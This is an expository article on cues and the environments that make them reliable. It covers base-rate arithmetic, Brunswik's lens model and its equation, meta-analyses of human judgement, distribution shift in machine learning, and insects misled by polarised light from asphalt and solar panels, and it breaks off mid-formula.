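# Cues and the environments that make them reliable

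## What a cue is and why it can fail

A cue is an observable property that a system uses as evidence of something it cannot observe directly, called the target. The system can be a person, an animal, an instrument or a computer program, all of which often rely on cues. For example, a doctor infers an infection from a fever, and a spam filter sorts messages by their wording. The study of cues began in the psychology of perception in the 1930s, and related questions have since come up in animal behaviour, human judgement, the philosophy of knowledge and machine learning. These fields share the problem that a cue is useful only while it correlates with its target, and whether it does depends on the system's environment.

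Suppose a shopper wants sweet fruit but cannot taste it before paying, so they judge by colour. Sweetness is the target and colour is the cue. "Buy the reddest ones" is a heuristic, a procedure that answers a question from a few cues and ignores other information, here smell, weight and date of harvest. The environment, which some authors call the "ecology", is the population of cases in which the shopper uses the rule, including which fruits are on sale, how many of them are sweet and how closely colour follows sugar. Cue validity is how well colour indicates sweetness in a given environment. Researchers measure it as a correlation, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik called "ecological validity", or as the share of correct answers that the cue alone would give. Reliability is the share of correct answers that the shopper's whole procedure gives in that environment. A cue has decoupled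 from its target when the correlation between them weakens, disappears or reverses.

Poirier, Luzardo and colleagues (2026), in *Which Fruit Traits Correlate Reliably With Sugar Content*, tracked the colour, odour, hardness and sugar of bananas, mangoes and black currants over 16 days of ripening. They scored colour as a primate's eye would register it. Redness rose with sugar in bananas (a rank correlation of 0.426) and in mangoes (0.254), but fell with sugar in currants (−0.389), which darken as they sweeten. A shopper who had learned from bananas to prefer redder fruit would tend to pick the less sweet currants. Softness was more consistent, since all three fruits softened as they sweetened, though none of these correlations is strong. They also hold only within stated limits. The banana figures, for example, stop at day ten because the sugar began to fall after that.

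One common reason for relying on a cue is that checking the target directly takes too much effort or destroys the thing being checked. Poirier and colleagues had to cut the fruit up and press out the juice to measure sugar, so they did it last. In other cases, the target is hidden inside a body, far away, or still in the future, like tomorrow's storm or a borrower's repayment. The cue is available now and easy to observe.

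### One rule in two environments

Suppose the shopper's rule is to call a fruit sweet if it is red and not sweet otherwise. In orchard A, colour matches sweetness in 90% of the fruit, so the rule is 90% reliable there. In orchard B, colour matches sweetness in 10% of the fruit, so the same rule is 10% reliable.

If half the fruit in each orchard is sweet and half is red, the correlation between redness and sweetness is +0.8 in A and −0.8 in B. Colour is therefore as informative in B as in A, and the errors come from using A's rule in B. Someone who knew about the reversal could pick the fruit that is not red and be right 90% of the time. Colour would be useless if it agreed with sweetness 50% of the time.

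Now let 95% of the shopper's fruit come from A and 5% from B. Average reliability is the reliability in each orchard, weighted by that orchard's share of the cases:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86

An average of 86% is only four points below 90%, and a rule that was right 86% of the time in every orchard would have the same average. But this rule gets 140 of 1,000 fruits wrong, including 45 of the 50 from orchard B, so a customer who buys only B's fruit gets the wrong answer nine times in ten. The average also depends on the share of fruit from each orchard. If B's share grew to half, the average would drop to 50% without any change inside either orchard. A reliability figure therefore means little without its reference class, the set of cases over which it was computed.

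### When only the base rate changes

Decoupling can be much less dramatic than a reversal. Suppose red colour appears on 90% of sweet fruits and on 10% of the others, and suppose this never changes. What changes is the base rate b, the share of all fruits that are sweet. The probability that a red fruit is sweet is then, by Bayes' rule:

P(sweet | red) = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b))

At a base rate of 50%, a red fruit has a 90% chance of being sweet. At a base rate of 10%, the chance falls to 50%. Early in the season, when the base rate is 1%, it is about 8%. In that case, 100 of every 10,000 fruits are sweet, and 90 of those are red. Of the 9,900 that are not sweet, 990 are also red, so only 90 of the 1,080 red fruits are sweet.

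How reliable the cue appears now depends on the measure. The rule is still right for 90% of all fruits, because it correctly rejects most of the unsweet ones, but rejecting every fruit unseen would be right for 99%. The correlation between colour and sweetness has dropped from 0.8 to about 0.26. For somebody who acts only on the red fruits, the relevant figure is the 8% of them that are sweet.

### Four reasons why a cue and a target correlate

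Whether a change will break a cue depends on why the cue correlated with its target. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that when two events correlate, either one causes the other or a third thing causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains the principle and its difficulties. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, adds that the way cases enter the sample can also produce a correlation. A cue can therefore correlate with its target for four reasons: the cue causes the target, the target causes the cue, a third thing causes both, or the way cases were sampled links them.

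Often the target causes the cue, as an infection causes a fever. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of handwritten digits. Someone's intention to write a 7 causes the shape on the paper, so a program that reads the digit infers the cause from its effect. Such a cue fails when something stops the target from producing it, as a fever-reducing drug does, or when something else starts to produce it. A change in the target's base rate can also make the cue less reliable. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the inference from effect to cause shifts with the frequency of the cause, even when the mechanism from cause to effect stays the same. The red fruit at the start of the season was an example of this.

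When the cue causes the target, a change in how common the cue is should do less harm to prediction. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of predicting from a genome how a cell will splice its genetic messages. The basic splicing machinery may well be the same across species whose sequences differ. They caution that a rule fitted to limited data may predict poorly where the data were thin, even if the mechanism has not changed. An interruption between cause and effect, however, does break the link. In an example from *Causal Inference*, aspirin lowers the risk of heart disease by making blood platelets less prone to clump. Among people whose platelets already clump little, knowing who takes aspirin does not help predict who will fall ill.

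Other cues share a common cause with the target. Smoking makes people more likely to carry lighters and to get lung cancer, so carrying a lighter predicts lung cancer without causing it. The prediction fails when the common cause stops varying, so among non-smokers a lighter is no evidence of lung cancer. It also fails if something sets the cue independently of the common cause, such as a bank handing out free lighters. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, so jamming the barometer doesn't prevent the storm.

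Citrus peel colour and ripeness probably share a cause, the advancing season, rather than ripeness causing the colour. Julhia, Belmin and colleagues (2019), in *Acidity Drop and Coloration in Clementine*, followed orchards in Corsica through two harvests. Acidity fell along much the same curve in every orchard, but the timing of peel colouring varied. In 2014, the delay between acidity dropping to a fixed level and a fifth of the fruit turning orange ranged from 11 to 47 days across orchards. Temperature explains part of this. In *Examining the Role of Low Temperature in Satsuma Mandarin Fruit Peel Degreening*, picked mandarins lost their green in storage at 10 °C and 15 °C but not at 20 °C. Packers can also turn green fruit orange with ethylene gas, in which case the colour is evidence of the treatment.

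Selection is the least intuitive of the four. Suppose that sweetness and good looks are unrelated in the orchard, each occurring in half the fruit, and that a shop stocks any fruit with at least one of the two. Every ugly fruit on the shelf is then sweet, because the shop would otherwise have rejected it, but only half the good-looking ones are. Ugliness is therefore an excellent cue to sweetness in the shop, but it stops being one in the orchard or when the shop changes its buying policy. As *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (2020) recounts, Berkson showed in 1946 that two diseases can similarly correlate among hospital patients although they are independent in the population the patients come from.

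Some correlations have none of these sources. Chance produces some in small samples, and these shrink as the sample grows. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so high values of one go with high values of the other, though there is no plausible connection between them. Reichenbach's defenders answer that this is not a correlation in his sense, because two upward trends are not independent draws from a stable distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this answer might also exclude many of the ordinary examples that made the principle attractive. Either way, a shared trend gives someone choosing a cue no reason to expect the match to last.

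The correlation alone does not show which source produced it. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) draws similar distinctions for spurious features, the machine-learning term for input properties that predict the target in training but not dependably in use. Core features are those whose link to the target should hold wherever the system is used. The paper concludes that observed data can identify the source under special conditions, but that in general a person has to supply it from knowledge of how the data arose. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) addresses part of the problem with data from several contexts. It uses the relations that shift together between contexts to distinguish, where possible, hidden common causes from selection.

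### Why the failure can go unnoticed

The shopper could see a change in only one of the two numerical examples. When the share of sweet fruit falls from 50% to 1%, the share of red fruit also falls, from 50% to about 11%, and anyone who counts colours will notice. Counting colours would not distinguish orchard A from orchard B, because half the fruit is red in both and they differ only in how colour relates to sugar.

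Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it meets in use. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) distinguishes shifts in the inputs, in the base rates of the labels, and in the probability of a label given the input. The third kind, called concept shift, can happen on its own. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives an extreme case in which all cats become dogs and all dogs become cats, but the pictures stay the same. Someone who saw only the pictures could not tell that anything had changed.

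*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) applies a general argument to automated risk decisions. If the distribution of an input X stays the same, so does the distribution of anything computed from it, T(X), even if the link between X and the target has changed. An alarm based on inputs is one such T(X). So is the confidence score that a fixed program attaches to its answers, which is why a system can keep giving wrong answers with the same confidence as before.

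This limit applies only to pure cases, and many real changes leave a trace in the inputs. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observe that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently, and they compare methods for detecting a shift. The best method compressed the inputs with an already trained classifier, then ran a statistical test comparing new inputs with old ones. But the shifts in their experiments altered the inputs or the proportions of the labels, which such a test has some chance of catching.

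Someone has to learn the true outcomes of new cases to catch the rest, as *Explanation Shift* (2023) acknowledges about its own detection method. But people use a cue because the target is hard to check. The shopper eventually learns the outcome by eating the fruit. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repay their loans, but never whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

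Even a buyer who cuts fruit open may miss a small environment in which the cue has reversed. If 95% of the fruit comes from orchard A and 5% from orchard B, the cue should be right for about 86 of 100 randomly chosen fruits, compared with about 90 if they all came from A. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about three. The sample would include about five fruits from B, and the cue would be wrong for four or five of them, but the buyer can separate these from the rest only if someone recorded where each fruit came from.

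## Brunswik's measurement of cues, 1934 to 1964

Egon Brunswik gave psychologists a way to measure the link between a cue and its target. He trained in Vienna in the 1920s, where he joined the discussions of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, and later moved to Berkeley. His main subject was perception. The image an object casts on the eye depends on both its size and its distance, so a small image can come from a small thing nearby or a large thing far off. Yet people rarely mistake a distant bus for a toy, an ability psychologists call size constancy. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, treated this as an inference. The perceiver has several cues to size and distance, all fallible, and judges from them what is probably there. James Gibson, who also wanted to study vision in natural surroundings, held instead that people perceive objects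 directly, as Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues note in *Brunswik's Lens Model*.

### The lens model

Brunswik pictured the inference as light passing through a convex lens. Rays spread out from a point on one side and meet again at a point on the other. In his model, the first point is the target, the second is the judgement, and the cues lie between them. Wolf (2005), in *Brunswik's original lens model*, finds a prototype of the diagram in Brunswik's 1934 book and the finished version in a 1952 work. Brunswik contributed the measurement, but Kaufmann and colleagues credit the lens idea to his colleague Fritz Heider, who had little interest in experiments or numbers.

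In *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage give the example of a judge deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. The target is whether the defendant would abscond. The cues include the offence and the defendant's age and community ties. Each cue has a validity and a utilisation. Utilisation is the correlation between the cue and the judge's decisions. Achievement is the correlation between the decisions and the target over many cases.

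Cue validity is a fact about the environment, so researchers can measure it without studying anyone's judgments. Utilisation also depends on the person judging, and it need not match validity. Brunswik argued that the most valid cues should have the most influence on a well-adapted perceiver, but he suspected that many social stereotypes give a cue more influence than its validity warrants. Height, which he reports is among the best-established physical cues to intelligence, correlates with measured intelligence at only about 0.10 to 0.15. In one of his experiments, people rated the intelligence of 46 others from photographs, and their pooled ratings had a correlation of between zero and 0.1 with the measured values.

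### Size judgements in everyday life

To measure size constancy outside the laboratory, Brunswik had an assistant follow a student through her daily routine over four weeks and stop her at random moments. The student estimated the size of whatever she was looking at, its distance, and the size of its image, as a painter might. The assistant wrote down estimates too, then measured the object and its distance. Dhami and colleagues report 180 situations, but Brunswik's book gives 174. He analysed the 93 in which the object was at right angles to the student's line of sight.

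Her estimates of size correlated with true size at about 0.99. The size of the image on her eye was a much poorer guide, even though image size is always proportional to object size divided by distance. Among the 59 objects larger than 10 cm, object size and image size correlated at only 0.14, because she mostly saw the larger ones from farther away. Her estimates for the same 59 objects still correlated with true size at 0.95, so she must have used more than the image's size.

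The correlation of 0.99 partly reflects the enormous range of sizes, the largest being about 100,000 times the smallest. Brunswik computed the correlations on logarithms, and over such a range an estimate three or four times too large hardly lowers them. He acknowledged that the student occasionally made errors that large. Critics also objected that she might have remembered or worked out the sizes of familiar things instead of seeing them. Brunswik replied that her spontaneous and considered estimates varied somewhat independently, but the two correlated at 0.992, which is weak evidence that she was not drawing on knowledge. The results also come from just two people, the student and the assistant, whose estimates were about equally accurate.

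The study also let Brunswik compare validity with utilisation for a single cue, image size. It correlated with true distance at 0.08 across all 93 objects and −0.34 among the larger ones, and with the student's distance estimates at 0.11 and −0.47 respectively. She therefore relied on image size very little across the full set, where it was nearly useless, and used it in the right direction among the larger objects, where it carried some information.

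### Substituting one cue for another

Brunswik attributed accurate judgement from weak cues to vicarious functioning, his term for substituting one cue for another. A distant object tends to appear higher in the visual field, with more things between it and the viewer, and nearer objects may partly cover it. The two eyes also receive slightly different views. None of these cues is always available, but a perceiver who can switch between them usually has at least one. The bail judge does something similar when there is no record of a defendant's community ties and the judge turns to age, which may go with them. In passages that Wolf collects, Brunswik says that good judgement requires this substitution wherever single cues have limited validity.

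Substituting one cue for another helps only if the second still works when the first fails. A shopper who moves from bananas to currants can switch from redness to softness, because softer fruit has more sugar in both. Switching to another measure of the same colour would not help.

Perceivers also do not always switch cues when they could. Brunswik describes an experiment devised by Ludwig Kardos, in which a light grey disc hangs in a round hole in a light grey board. A shadow falls on the disc alone, with its edge hidden in the gap between disc and board, and the disc looks dark grey. If the experimenter enlarges the shadow so that its edge falls on the board, the disc looks much paler, because observers now have a cue that it is in the shade. The experimenter can instead leave the edge hidden and let observers see the shadow that the whole apparatus casts on the wall behind. Observers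 could infer from this that the disc is shaded, but it still looks dark, which Brunswik called the "stupidity" of perception.

Observers can also learn a cue that works only inside the experiment. In studies of size and shape constancy that Holaday and Eissler published in 1933, the nearer object stood on the same side in every series but one. In that one, observers viewed the scene through a camera, and the two objects changed places on its screen. On a scale where 1 means that judgements follow the object and 0 that they follow its image, average constancy fell to 0.03 for size and −0.12 for shape. Ordinary photographs do not have this effect, so Brunswik concluded that the observers had been using left and right as a cue to depth. Eissler's control trials offer some support. When he showed a shape face-on, observers saw it tilted to the side they were used to. But the tilt was only two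 or three degrees and soon wore off, which is a small effect to explain such a complete loss of constancy.

### How well nearness indicates a single object

People tend to see two lines as belonging together when they are close. The Gestalt psychologists, who studied how perception organises shapes into wholes, attributed this to how brain processes interact and thought experience played little part. Brunswik asked whether the tendency might also be useful. If lines that are close together are more often the two edges of one solid object, people could have learned from experience to use nearness as a cue.

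Brunswik and Joe Kamiya examined seven stills that a magazine had printed from a film and found 892 pairs of neighbouring parallel lines. They measured the gap in each pair and classified the pairs by what had produced them. In 334 pairs, the lines were the edges of a single object, such as a tree trunk or the crown of a hat. Another 171 enclosed a space between objects, such as a doorway. The rest came from ornaments, shadows and partly covered objects. The typical gap was 1.2 mm for single objects and 2.8 mm for spaces between objects.

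When they compared only these two groups, nearness correlated with belonging to one object at 0.34. With all 892 pairs, the correlation fell to 0.12, largely because shadows often run alongside an object's edge, with a typical gap of only 0.7 mm. When they compared shadows with single objects, the correlation was −0.22, so closer pairs were less likely to belong to one object. Brunswik noted that the film's strong artificial lighting might have produced an unusual number of shadows.

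Both positive correlations are too large to attribute to chance in a sample of this size, but a validity of 0.12 is very low, and seven stills from one film are a narrow sample of what people see. Brunswik wrote that the result shows only that there is something to learn, so it does not show that people learn to group lines by nearness. He added that his explanation would be much weaker if people or animals grouped lines in the same way where nearness had no validity.

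### Sampling situations as well as people

Both studies follow a method that Brunswik called representative design. He argued that experimenters who want to generalise to situations need to sample them, just as they sample people to generalise to people in general. The sample should preferably be random and come from the environment in question. Experimenters usually choose a few conditions and vary one thing at a time, or combine several factors so that every combination occurs equally often. This removes the natural correlations between cues and can produce combinations that never occur outside the laboratory. A perceiver who has adapted to those correlations may then behave untypically.

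Brunswik found that psychologists applied a double standard, using many judges but few people to be judged. In one study of whether people can judge intelligence from a face, 274 people judged 12 children. In another, 323 judges watched films of 15 students. A newspaper reported that a whole crowd had failed to tell a railroad president from a criminal on a stage, a test with only two cases. With 12 photographs, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.3, however many people judge them. Dhami and colleagues point out, though, that psychologists rarely draw random samples of people either, and mostly test students.

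An unrepresentative test can fail to predict performance in practice. During the Second World War, military examiners tested recruits' depth perception by having them line up rods at equal distance, with almost no cue available except the difference between the two eyes' views. A pilot landing an aeroplane has many other cues, and according to Brunswik, the test scores had no appreciable correlation with how well flyers judged depth in such tasks.

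A representative sample still requires a decision about what it should represent. Stanford Seidner, a doctoral student, photographed scenes from one person's daily routine, chose 600 points in them at random and measured their real distances. Brightness correlated with distance at up to 0.39 when he included points in the sky, but at −0.06 when he left them out. Practically all of the cue's validity came from the sky, which is bright and far away. The correlation for height in the picture dropped less, from 0.41 to 0.21. Neither way of counting is wrong, and the choice between them is an early example of the reference class problem that philosophers later debated in relation to reliable belief.

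### The objections of 1955

In 1955, *Psychological Review* published Brunswik's case for his method along with comments from other psychologists. Leo Postman defended the search for general laws, arguing that an uncertain environment does not make the laws of behaviour uncertain. He held that a person may respond regularly even to a misleading cue, and that controlled experiments are suited to finding that regularity. Ernest Hilgard objected to the central role Brunswik gave correlation and also preferred controlled experiments.

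Brunswik accepted some of this criticism. In a passage that Wolf quotes, he located the uncertainty in the relation between an organism and distant objects, and did not think that processes inside the organism had to be uncertain. He denied doubting that strict laws exist, but he doubted that they answered his question. The geometry of vision relates size, distance and image exactly, but working out how misleading image size would be on an ordinary day also requires finding out which sizes and distances occur together. In his reply to the critics, Brunswik urged psychologists to begin with whole achievements, such as seeing sizes correctly, and work down to the mechanisms.

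The two sides were largely asking different questions. An experiment can show how a cue affects a perceiver, which is hard to learn from a sample of daily life because cues there vary together. But such experiments, however many, cannot show how often the perceiver is right in a given environment. The amount of work the method required was a more serious problem. Brunswik admitted that the size study had taken an "almost inordinate amount of working time", and left open how practical the method would be. Dhami and colleagues found in 2004 that psychologists had widely accepted the idea that thinking adapts to its environment, but had largely not adopted the method.

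Brunswik's term for cue validity, "ecological validity", has acquired a second meaning. The psychologist Martin Orne later used it for how well an experiment's findings generalise outside the laboratory, and many researchers now use it in that sense, often for experiments that merely look realistic. A lifelike experiment can still present cues of low validity, as the film stills did. Dhami and colleagues call the newer usage unfortunate. *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"* defends both usages, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines whether its results generalise.

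### The lens model equation

Kenneth Hammond brought the lens model to clinical judgement in 1955. Ten psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median achievement was 0.47, as Kaufmann and colleagues report. A figure like this does not show whether the psychologists used the cues badly or the cues contained too little information. In 1964, Hammond, Carolyn Hursch and their co-workers, and then Ledyard Tucker, published equations that separate the two. Tucker's version became the standard one:

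r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

To use it, a researcher fits two linear models to the same cases. One predicts the target from a weighted sum of the cues, and the other predicts the judgements from the same cues with weights of its own. The symbols then mean the following:

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between judgements and target.
- R_e is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the target and the best linear prediction of it from the cues.
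- R_s is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgements and the linear model of the judge.
- G is matching, the correlation between the two models' predictions. It is high when the judge weights the cues as the environment does.
- C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It differs from zero if, for example, the judge uses a valid cue that the researcher left out.

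The equation follows from splitting the target and the judgements each into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. In a least-squares fit, the remainders do not correlate with the cues, so the correlation between target and judgements is the sum of one term from the predicted parts and one from the remainders. With both variables scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations R_e and R_s, and the remainders √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²).

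The shopper from the fruit orchards provides a simple check of the equation. The shopper judges by colour alone and applies the rule without exception, so R_s is 1 and C is 0. Colour predicts sweetness equally well in both orchards, with an R_e of 0.8. In orchard A, the rule matches the direction of the relationship between colour and sweetness, so G is +1 and achievement is +0.8. In orchard B, the relationship is reversed, so G is −1 and achievement is −0.8.

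With several cues, G can take any value in between. Suppose colour and softness are uncorrelated and vary equally, and a shopper gives colour twice the weight of softness. If both matter equally for sweetness, G is 0.95. If the environment changes so that only softness matters, G falls to 0.45, even though the shopper's weights have not changed.

The table compares the original environment with two altered ones for a judge with a consistency of 0.8 and a C of 0. The cues vary in the same way in all three environments.

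| Environment | G | R_e | R_s | r_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Cues lose most of their information | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Cues stay informative but matter differently | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.13 |

The judge is the same in all three rows. Like a program's confidence score, consistency does not depend on the target, so it cannot show that achievement has fallen. Computing G or R_e requires the true values of the target. The judge needs new cues if the old ones have lost their information, but if the old cues now matter differently, new weights would raise achievement again, to as much as 0.64 if G reached 1.

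### How accurate judges are on average

Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) collected the equation's terms from 78 papers covering 259 task environments. The published version (2008) covers 249. In the working paper, achievement averaged 0.55, matching 0.81, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80 and C 0.05. Judges in these studies thus typically weighted the cues fairly well, but lost accuracy because the cues were imperfect and the judgments were inconsistent.

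Matching and consistency were about as high in unpredictable environments as in predictable ones, with correlations with R_e of −0.01 and 0.08. Judges matched less well when there were more cues, with G averaging 0.88 for two or three cues and 0.71 for more than three. Other researchers later studied whether people do better to ignore most cues, as in the rule called Take The Best. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that their environments are not a random sample, which is the same complaint Brunswik made about psychology. The averages also compare different tasks, so they do not show how a judge fares when a familiar environment changes.

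Measurement error lowers such correlations, because even a perfect judge's estimates will not correlate perfectly with an imprecise measure of the target. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) corrected for this and other artefacts of study design. It used 31 studies with 49 tasks, excluding those in which judges received feedback as they went along. The corrections raised average achievement from 0.39 to 0.45, matching from 0.63 to 0.77, predictability from 0.73 to 0.81 and consistency from 0.77 to 0.85.

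These corrections need some care. Where studies did not report how reliable the judgements were, Kaufmann and colleagues assumed a value, often 0.90. Correcting for an imprecisely measured target gives a fairer estimate of the judge's accuracy, but correcting for the judge's own unreliability describes a more consistent judge than the one studied. In medicine, the second correction would overstate the accuracy of the diagnoses patients receive, which include the judge's errors. Missing studies may also matter. Allowing for unpublished results cut corrected achievement among business experts from 0.40 to 0.27. Before correction, achievement ranged from 0.22 in psychology to 0.50 in business, and experts did no better overall than students (0.37 against 0.40), although only one study compared the two directly.

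Inconsistency lowers a judge's accuracy, so a linear model of the judge, which applies the same weights every time, can outperform the judge. For the model, R_s is 1 and, with C at zero, achievement is G·R_e. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, this product averaged 0.64, against 0.55 for the judges. Kaufmann and colleagues put the gain at 0.23 after their corrections, but they subtracted the judges' uncorrected achievement (0.39) from the models' corrected figure (0.62). Subtracting the judges' corrected achievement (0.45) instead gives a gain of 0.17.

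A judge whose environment has changed gains little from being consistent. In the three environments of the table, a perfectly consistent model with the judge's weights would achieve 0.72, 0.27 and 0.16. The judge needs new weights, which have to come from information about the environment. In the learning studies that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, judges improved most when they were told how the cues related to the target, more than when they were told the correct answer after each case.

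## Animals misled by altered environments, from 1951

People can learn new weights for their cues, but many animals inherit theirs, so the weights reflect the environments in which their ancestors survived. Inherited rules can be simple and still very accurate. *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb* (Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, 2005) describes an ant that measures a possible nest cavity by walking around in it and leaving a scent trail. On its next visit, the ant judges the cavity's size by how often it crosses that trail, which it does 1.96 times as often in a cavity half as large.

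Animals that follow other inherited rules are easy to mislead. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), the biologist Niko Tinbergen collected cases in which animals preferred an artificial object to the real one. Oystercatchers tried to sit on a giant dummy egg instead of their own. Ringed plovers chose white eggs with black spots over their own, which are pale brown with darker spots. Male grayling butterflies chased black paper dummies more readily than brown ones coloured like a real female. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated cue that produces a stronger response than the real thing.

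These preferences make more sense given what the animals' ancestors encountered. If the larger objects around an oystercatcher's nest were more often healthy eggs, birds that favoured larger objects would have left more young. No egg was ever large enough for the preference to do harm, so selection would have favoured larger objects without setting an upper limit on size.

### Evolutionary and ecological traps

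People also create supernormal stimuli by accident. Male jewel beetles in Australia, for example, try to mate with brown beer bottles. In 2002, Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman proposed the term "evolutionary trap" for cases in which a sudden change in the environment makes a once useful choice harmful, although a better option is available. If the choice is where to live or breed, the trap is called an ecological trap, a term biologists had already used for decades. In an ecological trap, the cue an animal follows no longer reliably indicates good habitat.

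Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto argued in 2006 that an ecological trap can arise in three ways. An insect that breeds in water could encounter all three. A poor habitat can become more attractive, as when someone lays a shiny black surface over dry ground. A good habitat can become worse while looking the same, as when pesticide runs into a creek. Both changes can also happen together, as when crude oil makes a pond darker and shinier but also deadly. The polluted creek resembles orchard B from the fruit example, because the cue doesn't reveal the change.

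Robertson and Hutto distinguished two strengths of ecological trap. In an equal-preference trap, animals choose the poor habitat as readily as the good one, and in a severe trap they prefer the poor one. Demonstrating either requires evidence of the animals' preferences and evidence that they survive or reproduce less well in the poor habitat. Robertson and Hutto found few studies that had convincingly shown both.

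### Mayflies on asphalt and solar panels

Mayflies grow up in water. The adults live briefly, mate in swarms near the water and lay their eggs on its surface. They find water by the polarisation of the light it reflects. Sunlight vibrates in random directions, but light reflected from a smooth, level surface vibrates mostly horizontally. The degree of polarisation measures how far one direction dominates, from 0% to 100%. Dry stones reflect almost unpolarised light, so horizontal polarisation used to be a good cue to water.

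Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, watched six mayfly species swarm, mate and lay eggs on a dry road beside a mountain creek near Budapest. A female's egg packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and eggs laid on asphalt die. To find out what attracted the insects, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted landings on a 10 cm square of each sheet for 30 seconds. In 14 counts on one evening in May 1996, one species landed 530 times on shiny black plastic, ten times on shiny white plastic and four times on aluminium foil.

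Darkness did not explain why the black plastic attracted the mayflies. Matt black cloth was about as dark, but its degree of polarisation was only 9%, compared with 55% for the plastic. In five counts of another species, there were 241 landings on the plastic and one on the cloth. Temperature did not explain the choice either, since the sheets were equally warm. The swarm followed a black sheet when the researchers carried it slowly along and kept it level, but ignored it when they held it upright, so that its reflections were no longer horizontally polarised.

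Asphalt can also provide the cue, horizontally polarised light, more consistently than a creek does. Ripples vary the direction of polarisation, and light returning from beneath the water's surface is vertically polarised, which cancels part of the horizontal polarisation. Asphalt absorbs the light that enters it, so only light reflected from its surface remains. Kriska and colleagues therefore described the road as a supernormal stimulus. Their counts do not prove this, because they compared the sheets with one another and not with the creek. The researchers also counted landings, so one insect could be counted several times, and the counts do not show what share of the creek's mayflies laid eggs on the road.

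The insects could have saved their eggs by using a second cue. Some water insects land on an unsuitable surface, detect the problem and leave, but the researchers saw none of the six species do this. The researchers suggested that the polarisation might be strong enough to override the insects' other senses. This failure to switch cues is the opposite of Brunswik's vicarious functioning, in which a perceiver turns to another cue when one fails.

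Solar panels polarise light even more strongly. At a certain angle, their reflections are almost completely polarised, whereas reflections from natural water are typically 30% to 70% polarised. Gábor Horváth, Miklós Blahó and colleagues tested panels and other surfaces outdoors for *Reducing the Maladaptive Attractiveness of Solar Panels to Polarotactic Insects* (2010). Mayflies and horseflies were among the insects most attracted to the panels, and they made egg-laying movements above them more often than above less polarising surfaces, including water. The asphalt study lacked this comparison with water, which matters because a trap is severe only if animals prefer it to their natural habitat.

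The same team then divided the dark surface with white lines, which do not polarise light. The divided panels were 10 to 26 times less attractive than undivided ones. Enviweb, an environmental news site, reports that the lines reduce electrical output by about 1.8% because they cover part of the panel. The lines may work mainly by reducing the dark area. In a later experiment with oil traps, catches of long-legged flies fell as the white share of the surface grew, but breaking up the dark area made no significant difference. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* (2020) reports that panel covers with a texture moulded from rose petals barely attracted horseflies and one species of mayfly.

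It is less clear how much harm the panels do. The university press release *Solar panels can attract breeding water insects* (2010) warned that local populations could collapse, but, as Enviweb points out, the study measured attraction and not its effect on reproduction. The study is therefore strong evidence of a preference, but much weaker evidence of how much that preference harms a population.

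### When following the cue is worse than ignoring it

In a simple model, a mayfly lays eggs on any surface whose degree of polarisation exceeds a threshold. *Why is it worth flying at dusk for aquatic insects* adds a second threshold, for how far the direction of polarisation may deviate from the horizontal.

Kriska, Bernáth and colleagues (2009), in *Degrees of polarization of reflected light eliciting polarotaxis in dragonflies*, tried to measure the first threshold. They placed five trays of salad oil, from white to black, on the road by the same creek and caught 939 mayflies. The table gives the degree of polarisation in blue light.

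| Tray | Degree of polarisation | Mayflies caught |
|---|---|---|
| White | 17% | 15 |
| Light grey | 24% | 23 |
| Medium grey | 32% | 35 |
| Dark grey | 55% | 132 |
| Black | 92% | 734 |

They concluded that three of the four mayfly species had a threshold between 55% and 92%, and the fourth between 32% and 55%. The 1998 study had suggested a threshold between 9% and 15%, but it measured its surfaces from a different angle, which gives lower values. The counts would also have looked like this if the mayflies had just chosen the best of five neighbouring trays, so a mayfly with no better option might accept a lower value.

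Wherever the threshold lies, it produces two kinds of error. The insect sometimes accepts dry ground and sometimes rejects water. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, derive when an animal does better with such a rule than by ignoring the cue. Their example is a jellyfish that flees when it senses a predator's touch, but the condition also fits a mayfly that would otherwise lay on the first surface it met:

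(1 − b)·L·(1 − F) − b·H·M > K

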